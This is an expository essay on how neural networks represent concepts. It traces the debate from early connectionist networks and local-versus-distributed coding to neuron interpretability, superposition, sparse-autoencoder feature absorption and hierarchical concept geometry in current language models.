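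Three of the six units that encoded the first person had an obvious interpretation. One encoded nationality (English or Italian), another encoded generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. No input or output unit stood for any of these properties. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar patterns.

These properties help with the task. Nobody in the trees married a foreigner, so the answer always has the same nationality as the person in the question. Generation helps when combined with the relationship, since a mother is always one generation older than her child. Hinton called this kind of step a micro-inference. In his example, a unit turns on when the first person is old and the relationship requires two people of the same age, and then activates "old" for the second person. One such unit helps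 with many facts, including facts about people new to the network.

The network had no comparable need to encode a person's sex, even though every relationship word in the task indicates the sex of the person who is the answer. Colin and Charlotte are brother and sister, so they have the same parents, uncles and aunts. The training set includes a question about a sister only for Colin and a question about a brother only for Charlotte. The network could therefore give them identical patterns and still answer every question correctly. Whether a property gets a unit depends on whether it helps with the task, not just on whether it is true of the items.

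Hinton also suggested listing the people for whom a unit is active instead of saying that the unit means "old". This avoids arguing about whether the network really understands what "old" means. Each unit then divides the people into two groups, and in a good set of units these divisions make the regularities of the domain easy to express. The network's patterns for people contained "is Italian" by the strictest of the five conditions for containing a property, which requires that the property can be read from one unit using a threshold.

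### NETtalk's vowels

NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, took seven letters at a time as input and had 80 hidden units and 26 outputs that described speech sounds. Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the hidden units' activation patterns for each of 79 letter-sound pairs, such as "c" pronounced as "k", and grouped the averages by similarity. The main division was between vowels and consonants, although no single hidden unit distinguished the two. About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for a typical input, so Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that the code was neither local nor spread over the whole layer.

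Why one network developed a nationality unit and the other developed no vowel unit is unclear, because they differed in size, task and training. One difference is that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams shrank every weight in the family-tree network by 0.2 per cent after each correction, which removed weights that had little effect and made the rest easier to interpret. But shrinking the weights does not by itself favour a separate unit for nationality. In linear networks like those of Saxe and colleagues, rotating the hidden patterns leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged. The nationality unit must therefore depend partly on the S-shaped curve or the starting weights. Two training runs are too few to show how reliably such units appear.

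### Feldman's middle position

The strongest advocates of local coding based their arguments on the brain. In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed that perception should be explained at the level of single neurons, and that each high-level neuron directly causes an element of what we perceive. The opposite view was that every memory is spread over all the neurons of a region, as a hologram spreads an image over a whole plate.

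Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, rejected both. One neuron per concept would need too many neurons. Vision is sensitive to at least six local properties, such as orientation and hue. With ten values for each, there are a million combinations at every point of the visual field, and the narrowest stage of the visual system has about a million points. That makes 10¹² neurons for early vision alone, when the whole brain has about 10¹¹. If each neuron is finely tuned to one property and five times more coarsely to the others, the number per point falls from 1,000,000 to

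6 × 10 × 2⁵ = 1,920

because there are six sets of neurons, each with ten fine divisions of one property and two coarse divisions of the other five. A common objection to local coding is that neurons die every day and would take concepts with them. Feldman thought this much weaker, since three or five copies of each unit would solve the problem.

Feldman's main objection to widely shared codes was cross-talk. Suppose a network represents each number by two units, one for its size and one for whether it is odd or even, so that 2 is "less than 3" and "even". If 1 and 4 are active together, 1 switches on "less than 3" and 4 switches on "even". The network now has the code for 2, though 2 was never entered, and if it is multiplying 1 by 4 it could answer 8 instead of 4. Separate inputs for the first and second numbers would fix this case, but Feldman thought it showed how delicate such computation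 is.

He also argued that shared codes leave information implicit, so later stages cannot easily use it, and he thought this was a major reason why no fully distributed model had gone beyond one level. That point is now out of date, because networks with many trained layers have since been built. He favoured a compact code, in which a concept activates a small number of units, perhaps ten.

Feldman anticipated the reply that the difference between the two codes is only a choice of axes, since a suitable rotation can turn any pattern into a single active unit. He answered that no single rotation could do this for all concepts unless they were independent, and there are too many for that. He added that each unit applies a threshold to its own total, an operation that rotation does not preserve. This thresholding explains why units can matter more than other directions in a layer.

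### Holding several words at once

An invented example shows how cross-talk could push a network towards local codes. Four words have patterns over four units: "cat" is (1, 1, 0, 0), "dog" is (0, 0, 1, 1), "cow" is (1, 0, 1, 0) and "pig" is (0, 1, 0, 1). Each pattern identifies one word when it appears alone, but "cat" and "dog" together give (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do "cow" and "pig". With one unit per word, the two pairs would give different patterns.

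In 2014 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested whether training would produce this solution. They trained a recurrent network, which feeds its previous activity back in, to hold several words at once in the same hidden units. Some units came to respond to a single word and others to a single letter. The more words the network had to hold at once, the more of these units it developed. Nobody had built local codes into the network, so the result is good evidence that ordinary training can produce them when the task makes blends ambiguous.

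Networks can also avoid ambiguity without selective units. Smolensky's tensor products keep John and Mary distinct without a unit for either, and a language model has a separate pattern for each position in a text. A network that holds words in separate places has less need for a unit for each word. Rumelhart's network processed one item at a time, so it didn't need such units to avoid ambiguity.

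Mike Page made a more general case for localist models in his "localist manifesto" of 2000. He counts a model as localist if some of its units each respond most strongly to one familiar thing, even if its other layers use distributed patterns. Such a model can still generalise, which weakens the argument that only shared units allow generalisation. If a layer of features feeds into one unit for chimpanzees and another for gorillas, a gorilla partly activates the chimpanzee unit and the information linked to it. Page also pointed out that networks with heavily shared weights tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new.

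### Selective units and sole representatives

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from single neurons in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. One neuron fired for many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for other people. In 2009 Bowers argued that findings like this fit local coding much better than most psychologists had assumed.

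David Plaut and James McClelland replied in 2010 that Bowers had too narrow a view of distributed representation. A distributed code can be sparse, with few units active for each thing, and its units will then look very selective. Their deeper objection was that localists had not said how to specify the set of things a unit represents. A unit that responds to Jennifer Aniston might represent her, or actresses of a certain appearance, or the cast of a television series, and a list of the pictures that activate it is not enough to determine which.

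The number of pictures matters too. Suppose a patient knows 20,000 people and things, a neuron responds to 50 of them, and the researchers show 100 pictures. If one picture activates the neuron, the chance that none of the other 99 will is about 78 per cent, so most such neurons would appear to respond to only one thing.

Even if a unit responds to only one thing, thousands of others could respond to the same thing, and removing it might change nothing. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues tested this in trained image classifiers by deleting units and measuring the loss of accuracy. They found that a unit's selectivity for one class of image poorly predicted how much the network depended on it, so selectivity is weak evidence that a network relies on a unit.

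### Units in current language models

In a language model, each position in a text has a running pattern, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Some layers do this with a large set of hidden units that process each position separately, and researchers usually call these units the model's neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. In many recent models the activation can be negative, which reverses the vector's sign.

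For several years, the standard view was that such units mix unrelated things. The Transformer Circuits Thread gave the example of a unit in an image model that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a layer has more feature directions than units. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of trained networks, disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He now thinks the unit responded to a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

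Cammarata treats a unit's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". From preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of units in an older model interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

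Counting poles separately gives a higher figure than counting whole units. If the two poles of a unit were independent, about 81 per cent of units (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, and many of those would have a different job at each. Counting poles separately is reasonable because later layers can respond to the sign, but one unit may then serve two properties.

Cammarata acknowledges that his percentage also depends on what counts as one job. He describes a unit that first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this spread to related inputs recursive generalization. A unit for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether it has one job or several depends on how weak an activation one counts. The news report quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who regards the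 essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' workings is understood. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because one can label what a unit responds to without understanding what the model does with it.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), applied a more systematic method to a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It traced which earlier units drive each unit and which later ones use its output, and grouped these routes into "modes". Most units had a single mode, or one whose effect was by far the largest. A unit for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. AI agents then wrote a short description of each unit, and a second model used the description to predict whether the unit would fire in a given passage.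 Its predictions were right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.

This is a fairly easy test. The description "birds" would pass even if the unit actually detected feathers, because random text rarely mentions either. To tell the two apart, the researchers would need passages about plucked chickens and feathered hats. Tigges and colleagues also have a harder test, in which the description has to stand in for the unit's activation word by word. This substitution reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage caused by removing the unit. They also state that some units really do mix different things.

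*NeuronScope* (2026) makes the opposite assumption, that many units respond to several distinct patterns. Its method splits a unit's strongest activations into groups and describes each group separately. In three open language models, these descriptions matched the units' activations better than those from existing single-pass methods. The result does not refute Cammarata, because a longer description would also better fit a unit with one main function and several related minor ones.

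Tigges and colleagues also found that the model predicts almost as well without its weakly active units. It divides many of its units into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each word. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the units in the chosen experts, prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of units needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed for each word rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Both numbers are far larger than the ten or so units in Feldman's compact code.

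### What the units add

Most of this work examines which inputs activate a unit. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from a research programme at the AI company Anthropic, looked mainly at what each unit contributes to the output. They interpreted the vectors that units add, then tested their interpretations by switching units off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

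One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answer contains the name John in both cases, so the unit serves a single function when described by its output. Someone who looked only at the inputs would say it mixes software with the Bible, and an automatic description of when it activates does not mention "John".

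The model's design explains part of this consistency. A unit always adds the same vector, with only its size and sign varying, so its contributions to different texts cannot be unrelated. The empirical finding is that this vector can usually be read as a single concept. Later layers might still use that concept for different purposes.

Shone and Dunlap also studied how models recall facts. They usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, and those units generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be distributed over many units that are each interpretable. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had assumed that the hidden units of a distributed network have no clear meaning, which appears to be false for these facts.

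### One main job and a unit for feathers

To meet the strict condition, a unit for feathers must respond to everything with feathers and to nothing without them. Having one main function guarantees at most one of these two requirements. Suppose a text collection mentions feathered things 1,000 times, and a unit is active for 40 of these mentions, all about ducks, and for nothing else. This unit has one function and never responds to anything without feathers, but it misses 96 per cent of the mentions. A model could cover the rest with separate units for owls, pillows and arrows.

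Cammarata's own findings suggest that larger networks develop more specific units. He trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had one unit for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had units for specific cars instead. If the same is true for birds, a small network is more likely than a large one to have a single unit for the whole category, even though both networks have units that are easy to interpret.

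In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested how well selected units detect a broad property, whether a text is harmful. The units generally did better than searching for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. We would expect this result if each unit detects only some harmful texts.

Many of the jobs are also unlike the features that philosophers and psychologists had in mind, because detecting "diy" or adding the word "John" is an operation on text. A unit that added the word "feathers" after "robins have", "a pillow stuffed with" and "tarred and" would have one job by Shone and Dunlap's standard. It would correspond to the "feathers" output in Rumelhart's network, and would not show whether the pattern for "robin" in earlier layers had a part that stood for feathers.

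The findings also concern only the hidden units that write to the residual stream. The residual stream carries the pattern for "robin" from one layer to the next. It mostly passes on sums without applying a nonlinear function to each element, so Feldman's reason for treating units as special is much weaker there. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this split, with features packed together in the residual stream but not in the hidden units.

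If Cammarata is broadly right, the code in these hidden units resembles the network whose units stood for "has hooves" and "swims". The code would be nearly local for the jobs that units do, but it would still represent a robin with many units, since a single word activates many thousands of them. The pattern for a robin would then have meaningful parts, which Fodor and Pylyshyn required of a constituent structure. Whether FEATHERS is among those parts depends on what the active units respond to and add when the model reads "robin", which we can't tell from an average over all units.

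## Features as directions, and what sparse autoencoders do to them

There is little reason to expect any one unit of a language model's residual stream to stand for feathers, so researchers look for directions instead. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each property as a direction, and an activation pattern is approximately a weighted sum of the directions for the properties it represents. If so, the robin pattern can contain feathers as one term of the sum, even if no unit stands for feathers.

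Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, divided the hypothesis into two claims. One is that we can describe patterns in terms of features that we can understand independently of one another. The other is that each feature has a direction. If two features have directions W₁ and W₂ and are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the pattern is

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂

and further features add further terms. The best-known evidence comes from vectors that simple networks learn for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Elhage and colleagues also argued that directions suit the way networks compute, because a unit in the next layer can pick one out in a single step.

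According to the hypothesis, feathers would add the same vector to the patterns for robins, ducks and feather pillows. This is stronger than claiming that some weighted sum separates feathered things from everything else. In Rumelhart's network, adding the robin and canary input units separates the birds, even though the two inputs have nothing in common. Smolensky's coffee example fits the hypothesis only loosely, because coffee contributes something different in each context.

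The answer also depends on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues preferred to count a property as a feature if a large enough network would reliably dedicate a unit to it, though they admitted that this definition is slightly circular. They rejected "any function of the input" because it would include arbitrary mixtures such as cat plus car, and "any property a person can understand" because a network might use a chemical property that no chemist has discovered.

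### More directions than units

A layer of n units can have only n directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features often occurred together, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

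In the pentagon, a later unit reads a feature by multiplying the pattern by the feature's direction, element by element, and adding the results. An active feature gives a reading of 1 on its own direction, 0.31 on each of the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 on each of the other two. A threshold removes the false readings. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are active, their sum is exactly the absent feature's direction at a strength of 0.62, so the pattern appears to contain the absent feature. Feldman's cross-talk between numbers was the same kind of problem. It seldom arises if features seldom occur together. Larger layers also have much more room for separate directions, and two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02.

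### Composition and superposition

In a 2023 note for the Transformer Circuits Thread, Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the pentagon experiment, pointed out that people use "distributed representation" for two different strategies. He borrowed an example about coloured shapes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. A layer of on-off units could represent four colours and four shapes with any of these codes.

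| Code | Units | Pattern for a red square | Can one later unit select everything red? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit for each coloured shape | 16 | One active unit | Yes |
| A unit for each colour and each shape | 8 | Two active units | Yes |
| An arbitrary pattern for each coloured shape | 4 | Any combination | Usually not |

The eight-unit code uses composition, because it builds the pattern for a red square from a part for red and a part for square. The four-unit code uses superposition, because it packs 16 unrelated items into a few units.

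Olah argues that composition and superposition compete. A layer of m on-off units has 2^m possible patterns. It can use them for m features that occur in every combination, or for up to 2^m items that never occur together, but not for both. Hinton and colleagues had said that distributed patterns generalise well and use units efficiently. On Olah's account, the generalisation comes from composition and the efficiency from superposition, so a network usually has to give up some of one to get more of the other. It can combine the two strategies if only a few features are present at a time.

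Finding a direction for a concept may not show that the code has a feature for it. In the code with 16 units, a probe could detect "red" perfectly by adding up the four units for red shapes, but Olah denies that this code has a red feature.

The linear representation hypothesis therefore doesn't settle whether BIRD contains FEATHERS. A model might build its bird patterns by adding a "feathers" direction to a "bird" direction, or it might have a single direction for birds and use later weights to derive "feathers" from it. Both representations are linear, but FEATHERS is part of the pattern only in the first case. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out which directions add up to the bird patterns.

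### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find these directions without labels. It relies on a version of the hypothesis that *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states formally: each pattern is approximately a sum of a few directions from a dictionary with more directions than the layer has units.

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the pattern x at one layer for every token (a word or piece of a word).
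2. An encoder turns x into a list of latent activations, f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc). The function σ sets negative values, and in some designs small ones, to zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction and adds up the results, x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.
4. The training program adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the total activation of the m latents, which pushes most activations to zero. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers often fix the directions at length 1. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a set number of the largest activations.

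In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight sparse autoencoders on one layer of the small language model GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. The average number of latents active at a time stayed between 35 and 44 across all dictionary sizes. Researchers name each latent by looking at the texts that activate it. For example, they might name a latent "feathers" if it responds to mentions of plumage and down pillows.

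*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) cites a mathematical argument that sparse coding can in principle recover features in superposition, but its own measurements showed that recovery falls short in practice.

### Why a "bird" latent takes over "feathers"

Suppose a model has two perpendicular directions of length 1, b for birds and f for feathers. Text about a bird always activates both, producing the pattern b + f. Text about a feather pillow produces f alone.

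The dictionary we want has one latent for b and one for f. For a bird, each has an activation of 1, for a total of 2. But a single latent with the merged direction (b + f)/√2, which also has length 1, can reconstruct the same pattern with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The "feathers" latent is then needed only for pillows. The encoder can keep it inactive for birds by giving it the weights f − b, which yield 1 − 1 = 0 for a bird and 1 for a pillow.

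| Dictionary | Total activation, bird | Total activation, pillow | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate "bird" and "feathers" latents | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Merged latent, with "feathers" silent on birds | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |

For 80 birds and 20 pillows, the total sparsity penalty is 180 with separate latents and 133 with the merged version. Both reconstruct every pattern exactly, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the merged version.

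There is also no barrier on the way. If the "bird" latent takes over only a fraction δ of the feathers direction, the total activation for a bird is

√(1 + δ²) + 1 − δ

This falls from 2 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and to 1.41 at δ = 1, so every small step towards merging lowers the loss.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues identified this effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and named it feature absorption. Their proof allows directions of any length, so the merged latent's sparsity penalty is only 1, but the conclusion is the same. Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones, such as separate latents for the feathers of birds, pillows and hats. Someone who finds all the narrow latents can reconstruct the broad category. Absorption is harder to notice because the "feathers" latent still looks right in every text that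 activates it.

Absorption requires that the specific feature never occurs without the general one. The containment model sets the same condition for FEATHERS to be part of BIRD, since BIRD must never occur without FEATHERS. So the stronger the case that a feature is part of a concept, the more the autoencoder's training favors absorbing that feature into the concept's latent instead of representing it separately.

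Exceptions weaken the effect but don't remove it. In one simulation, Chanin and colleagues left out the general feature in 5 per cent of the cases where the specific one occurred. When both features were present, the general feature's latent activated at 0.67 instead of 1. In another simulation, they varied the general feature's strength. Its latent was then weakly active (0.22) when both features were at full strength, and inactive when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75.

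### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues studied the first letter of a word because it is easy to check, whereas there is no agreed list of the texts in which a model should represent feathers. They trained linear probes to recognise each letter from the residual stream of the language model Gemma-2-2B, and looked for sparse autoencoder latents that recognised the same letters.

One latent in the third layer seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for the word "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a component along the probe's "S" direction about a fifth as large as the "S" latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it added roughly the same amount of "S" to the reconstruction. When the researchers switched it off, the model's preference for the answer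 "S" dropped far more than when they switched off any other latent. After they removed the "S" component from its direction, switching it off had no significant effect.

The pattern for "short" therefore contained "starts with S", which the probe could detect and the model used to spell. In the bird example, the dot product of b + f with f is 1 whichever dictionary we use, because the pattern is the same. If a "feathers" latent does not activate on "robin", that shows only how one autoencoder has divided up the pattern. To test whether the pattern lacks feathers, we would have to add up what all the active latents contribute along the feathers direction, or apply a probe to the pattern itself.

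Chanin and colleagues also defined an absorption rate. Among the words for which the probe recognised the letter, this is the share where all the latents for that letter were inactive and one other latent clearly carried the information. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and was more common in those with larger dictionaries and fewer active latents. The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it excludes cases where latents are only weakened or where several latents absorb a letter together.

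### Nested dictionaries and other remedies

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training to discourage absorption. They nested smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and trained each to reconstruct the pattern on its own. In one autoencoder, the smallest dictionary is the first 2,048 latents, the next is the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors at every size. If a general latent in the smallest dictionary were inactive whenever a specific latent in a larger one was active, the smallest dictionary would make large errors.

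With an average of 40 active latents on Gemma-2-2B, the nested dictionaries had an absorption rate of 0.05. Ordinary dictionaries of a similar design had a rate of 0.49, so their letter latents were missing in about half of the cases the probe got right. The nested dictionaries also needed an average of one latent per letter instead of three. But they explained 70 per cent of the variance in the patterns instead of 72 per cent, and took about 50 per cent longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues concluded that the faults come from short-sighted training objectives, not fundamental limitations.

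First letters may be a favourable case for nesting, however. If the smallest dictionary in the bird example has room for only one latent, a "feathers" latent leaves an error of 1 on each bird and none on a pillow, while the merged latent leaves none on a bird and 0.5 on each pillow. The "feathers" latent is therefore better only if pillows, hats and the like are more than twice as common as birds. "Short" is a tiny fraction of the words that start with S, but birds probably account for most of the feathers in ordinary text, in which case nesting would still favour the merged latent.

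*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that separate training runs will find the same useful features. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) trains general and specific latents as linked pairs, and reports that this finds hierarchical pairs much better than earlier autoencoders do.

Sparsity can also distort a dictionary in the opposite direction, so that one latent for fruit replaces separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when this happens if the penalty is λ for each active latent. If a text calls for k specific latents and each adds detail of size α, the single latent is cheaper when

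λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For three kinds of fruit and α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.375. In all 30 artificial settings tested, the switch occurred within 15 per cent of the predicted value. So whether a dictionary has a latent for apples can depend on a penalty the researcher chose.

### Whether there is one right dictionary

Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a model's true features. Leask and colleagues called these features canonical units, which must be unique, complete and indivisible, and tested whether autoencoders find them.

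One test of completeness added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some made the reconstruction worse because the smaller dictionary already had similar latents, while others improved it by adding information the smaller dictionary lacked. In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in a smaller dictionary of 768.

To test whether latents can be split into parts, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It had to rebuild each direction from about four of its own 2,304 "meta-latents". A latent for Albert Einstein was roughly a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of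 the time, against 20 per cent for guessing.

This looks like good evidence that EINSTEIN has constituents, though the meta-latents explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. Whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may be in the remaining 45 per cent, and an atomist could say that this remainder is the concept and the rest is associated information. The autoencoder that produced the meta-latents also has its own sparsity requirement, so we can be no more certain that the model uses its divisions than that it uses the original dictionary's.

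The dictionary changes with the training run as well as with its size. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a size to suit the task. Kenny Peng and colleagues, who defend the method for a narrower purpose, argued in 2025 that researchers should use autoencoders to discover unknown concepts and not to act on known ones. This seems a sensible division. A latent for something nobody had thought of is useful even if it has gaps, whereas for a known property such as having feathers, researchers can collect examples and train a probe. (The 2026 studies of single units suggest that many hidden units need no dictionary, but they do not cover the residual stream.)

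### Kinds within kinds

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) defined concept vectors by their effect on the model's output. Adding the vector for "animal" to the model's final activation pattern, for example, must make animal words more likely without changing the balance between mammals and birds. They proved that if such vectors exist, the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a second vector at right angles to it.

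For example, "animal" could be (1, 0), "bird" (1, 1) and "mammal" (1, −1). Subtracting "animal" from "bird" leaves (0, 1), which is at right angles to "animal". Here BIRD contains ANIMAL as a separable part, much as CHIMPANZEE contained APE in the design by Hinton and colleagues. The difference is that these parts are directions instead of groups of units.

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B with 593 categories of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into kinds and subkinds. They estimated each category's vector from some of its words and checked it on the rest. On a scale where words in the category should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the model's word vectors, the held-out words no longer scored close to 1.

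*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles would appear even without a real hierarchy. Before measuring angles, Park and colleagues apply a transformation that makes word vectors as independent as possible. Suppose it makes the vectors for "robin", "sofa" and "Tuesday" exactly perpendicular, each with length 1, and we define a made-up category whose vector is the average of the three. The dot product of this average with "robin" is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. The difference between "robin" and the category is therefore at right angles to the category, just as the theorem requires for a real hierarchy. The critics found the same geometry for nonsense categories and even for random word vectors from an untrained model.

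This is a strong objection to treating right angles as evidence of hierarchy. It does not explain away the result for held-out words, since a vector estimated from "robin" and "sofa" gives no reason to expect a high score for "Tuesday". The model's word vectors do group birds together, but it is much less certain that the representation of birds is built from the representation of animals.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler source for the geometry. Words that are closer together in WordNet's tree also occur near one another more often in text. They fitted this tendency with the formula 1.967 × e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of steps between two words in the tree. We can apply it to "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". Each word has a value of 1.967 with itself, 0.166 with its partner two steps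 away and 0.014 with the two words four steps away. The strength of the contrast between animals and plants is then

1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 = 2.105

while that of the contrast between birds and fish is 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.801. The broad division is stronger, as it was in the mathematical account of Rumelhart's network by Saxe and colleagues. Nava and Wyart found this order in simple word vectors and in Gemma-2B's output vectors. They conclude that the geometry need not come from any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

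The evidence in this debate mostly concerns the vectors a model uses to choose its next word, and it covers kinds such as ANIMAL, not properties such as having feathers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looks further inside models and includes names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". It uses a linear map from the pattern for a specific thing in one layer to the pattern for its kind in a later layer. Such a map can show that the kind is recoverable from the pattern, but the kind does not have to be one of the pattern's parts to be recoverable.

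### Circles

Some properties need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need several dimensions and cannot be split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. They grouped autoencoder latents with similar directions and examined what each group reconstructed. The days of the week formed a circle, and so did the months of the year. Circles suit problems that wrap around, such as finding the day three days after Friday. When they moved a model's activation pattern along the circle, the model's answer changed as they predicted.

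Goodfire researchers reexamined the circle of days in 2026. *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* (2026) repeated their analysis on Gemma-2-2b, using features from an Anthropic-trained relative of the sparse autoencoder, and found a cleaner circle than in the raw activations. Learned dictionaries can thus help reveal a curved shape if researchers look at several of their features together.

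Curved representations are a problem for the idea that each feature has its own direction, but properties can still be read along directions. If seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, a reading along Tuesday's direction gives 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out only Tuesday. An autoencoder could therefore have seven latents that each respond to the right day, while the order of the week would appear only in the angles between their directions. Having feathers is close to a yes-or-no property, so it could easily have a single direction, but the colour of a bird's feathers might not, because hues also form a circle.

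## Reading the properties of concepts out of language models

In a language model, the activation pattern at each position can depend only on the words up to that point, so the patterns at "robins" are the same in "Robins have" and "Robins can". If the model completes "Robins have" with "feathers", the pattern at "robins" may already have contained that property, or it may only have identified the bird, with later computation adding the property. Rumelhart's network divided these two steps in a similar way between its two hidden layers.

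Researchers have mostly studied this with named people, companies and places, because a question such as who owns Beats Music has one short answer. Their results apply to general concepts such as robins only by analogy.

### What the model adds while reading a name

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, gave two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, about 1,200 questions each that the model could answer correctly. They first traced when information reached the last position in the text, where the model predicts the answer. Information moves between positions only through the attention layers, so they blocked parts of the attention. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the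 other words lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, but in earlier layers. Information from the rest of the question therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) found the same order in four model architectures and eight families of prompts.

Geva and colleagues examined what the subject's pattern held by applying the model's final output step to it early and listing the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "suit" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after the researchers removed common words. The rate for the average of the name's input vectors in GPT-2 was only 4 per cent. Switching off the early layers of hidden units, ten at a time, lowered the rate by about 88 per cent, compared with less than 30 per cent for switching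 off attention. Most of the related words therefore come from the model's weights, and the model adds them while it processes the name.

"Related" is a loose standard, however. The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". When an attention layer passed the right answer to the last position, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, out of some 50,000 tokens, in the subject's own pattern. This is much better than chance, but the attention layer still had to select the answer from many candidates. In about 30 per cent of these cases in GPT-2, an attention head had weights that linked the subject's name directly to the answer, so part of the fact was in the readout as well as in the pattern.

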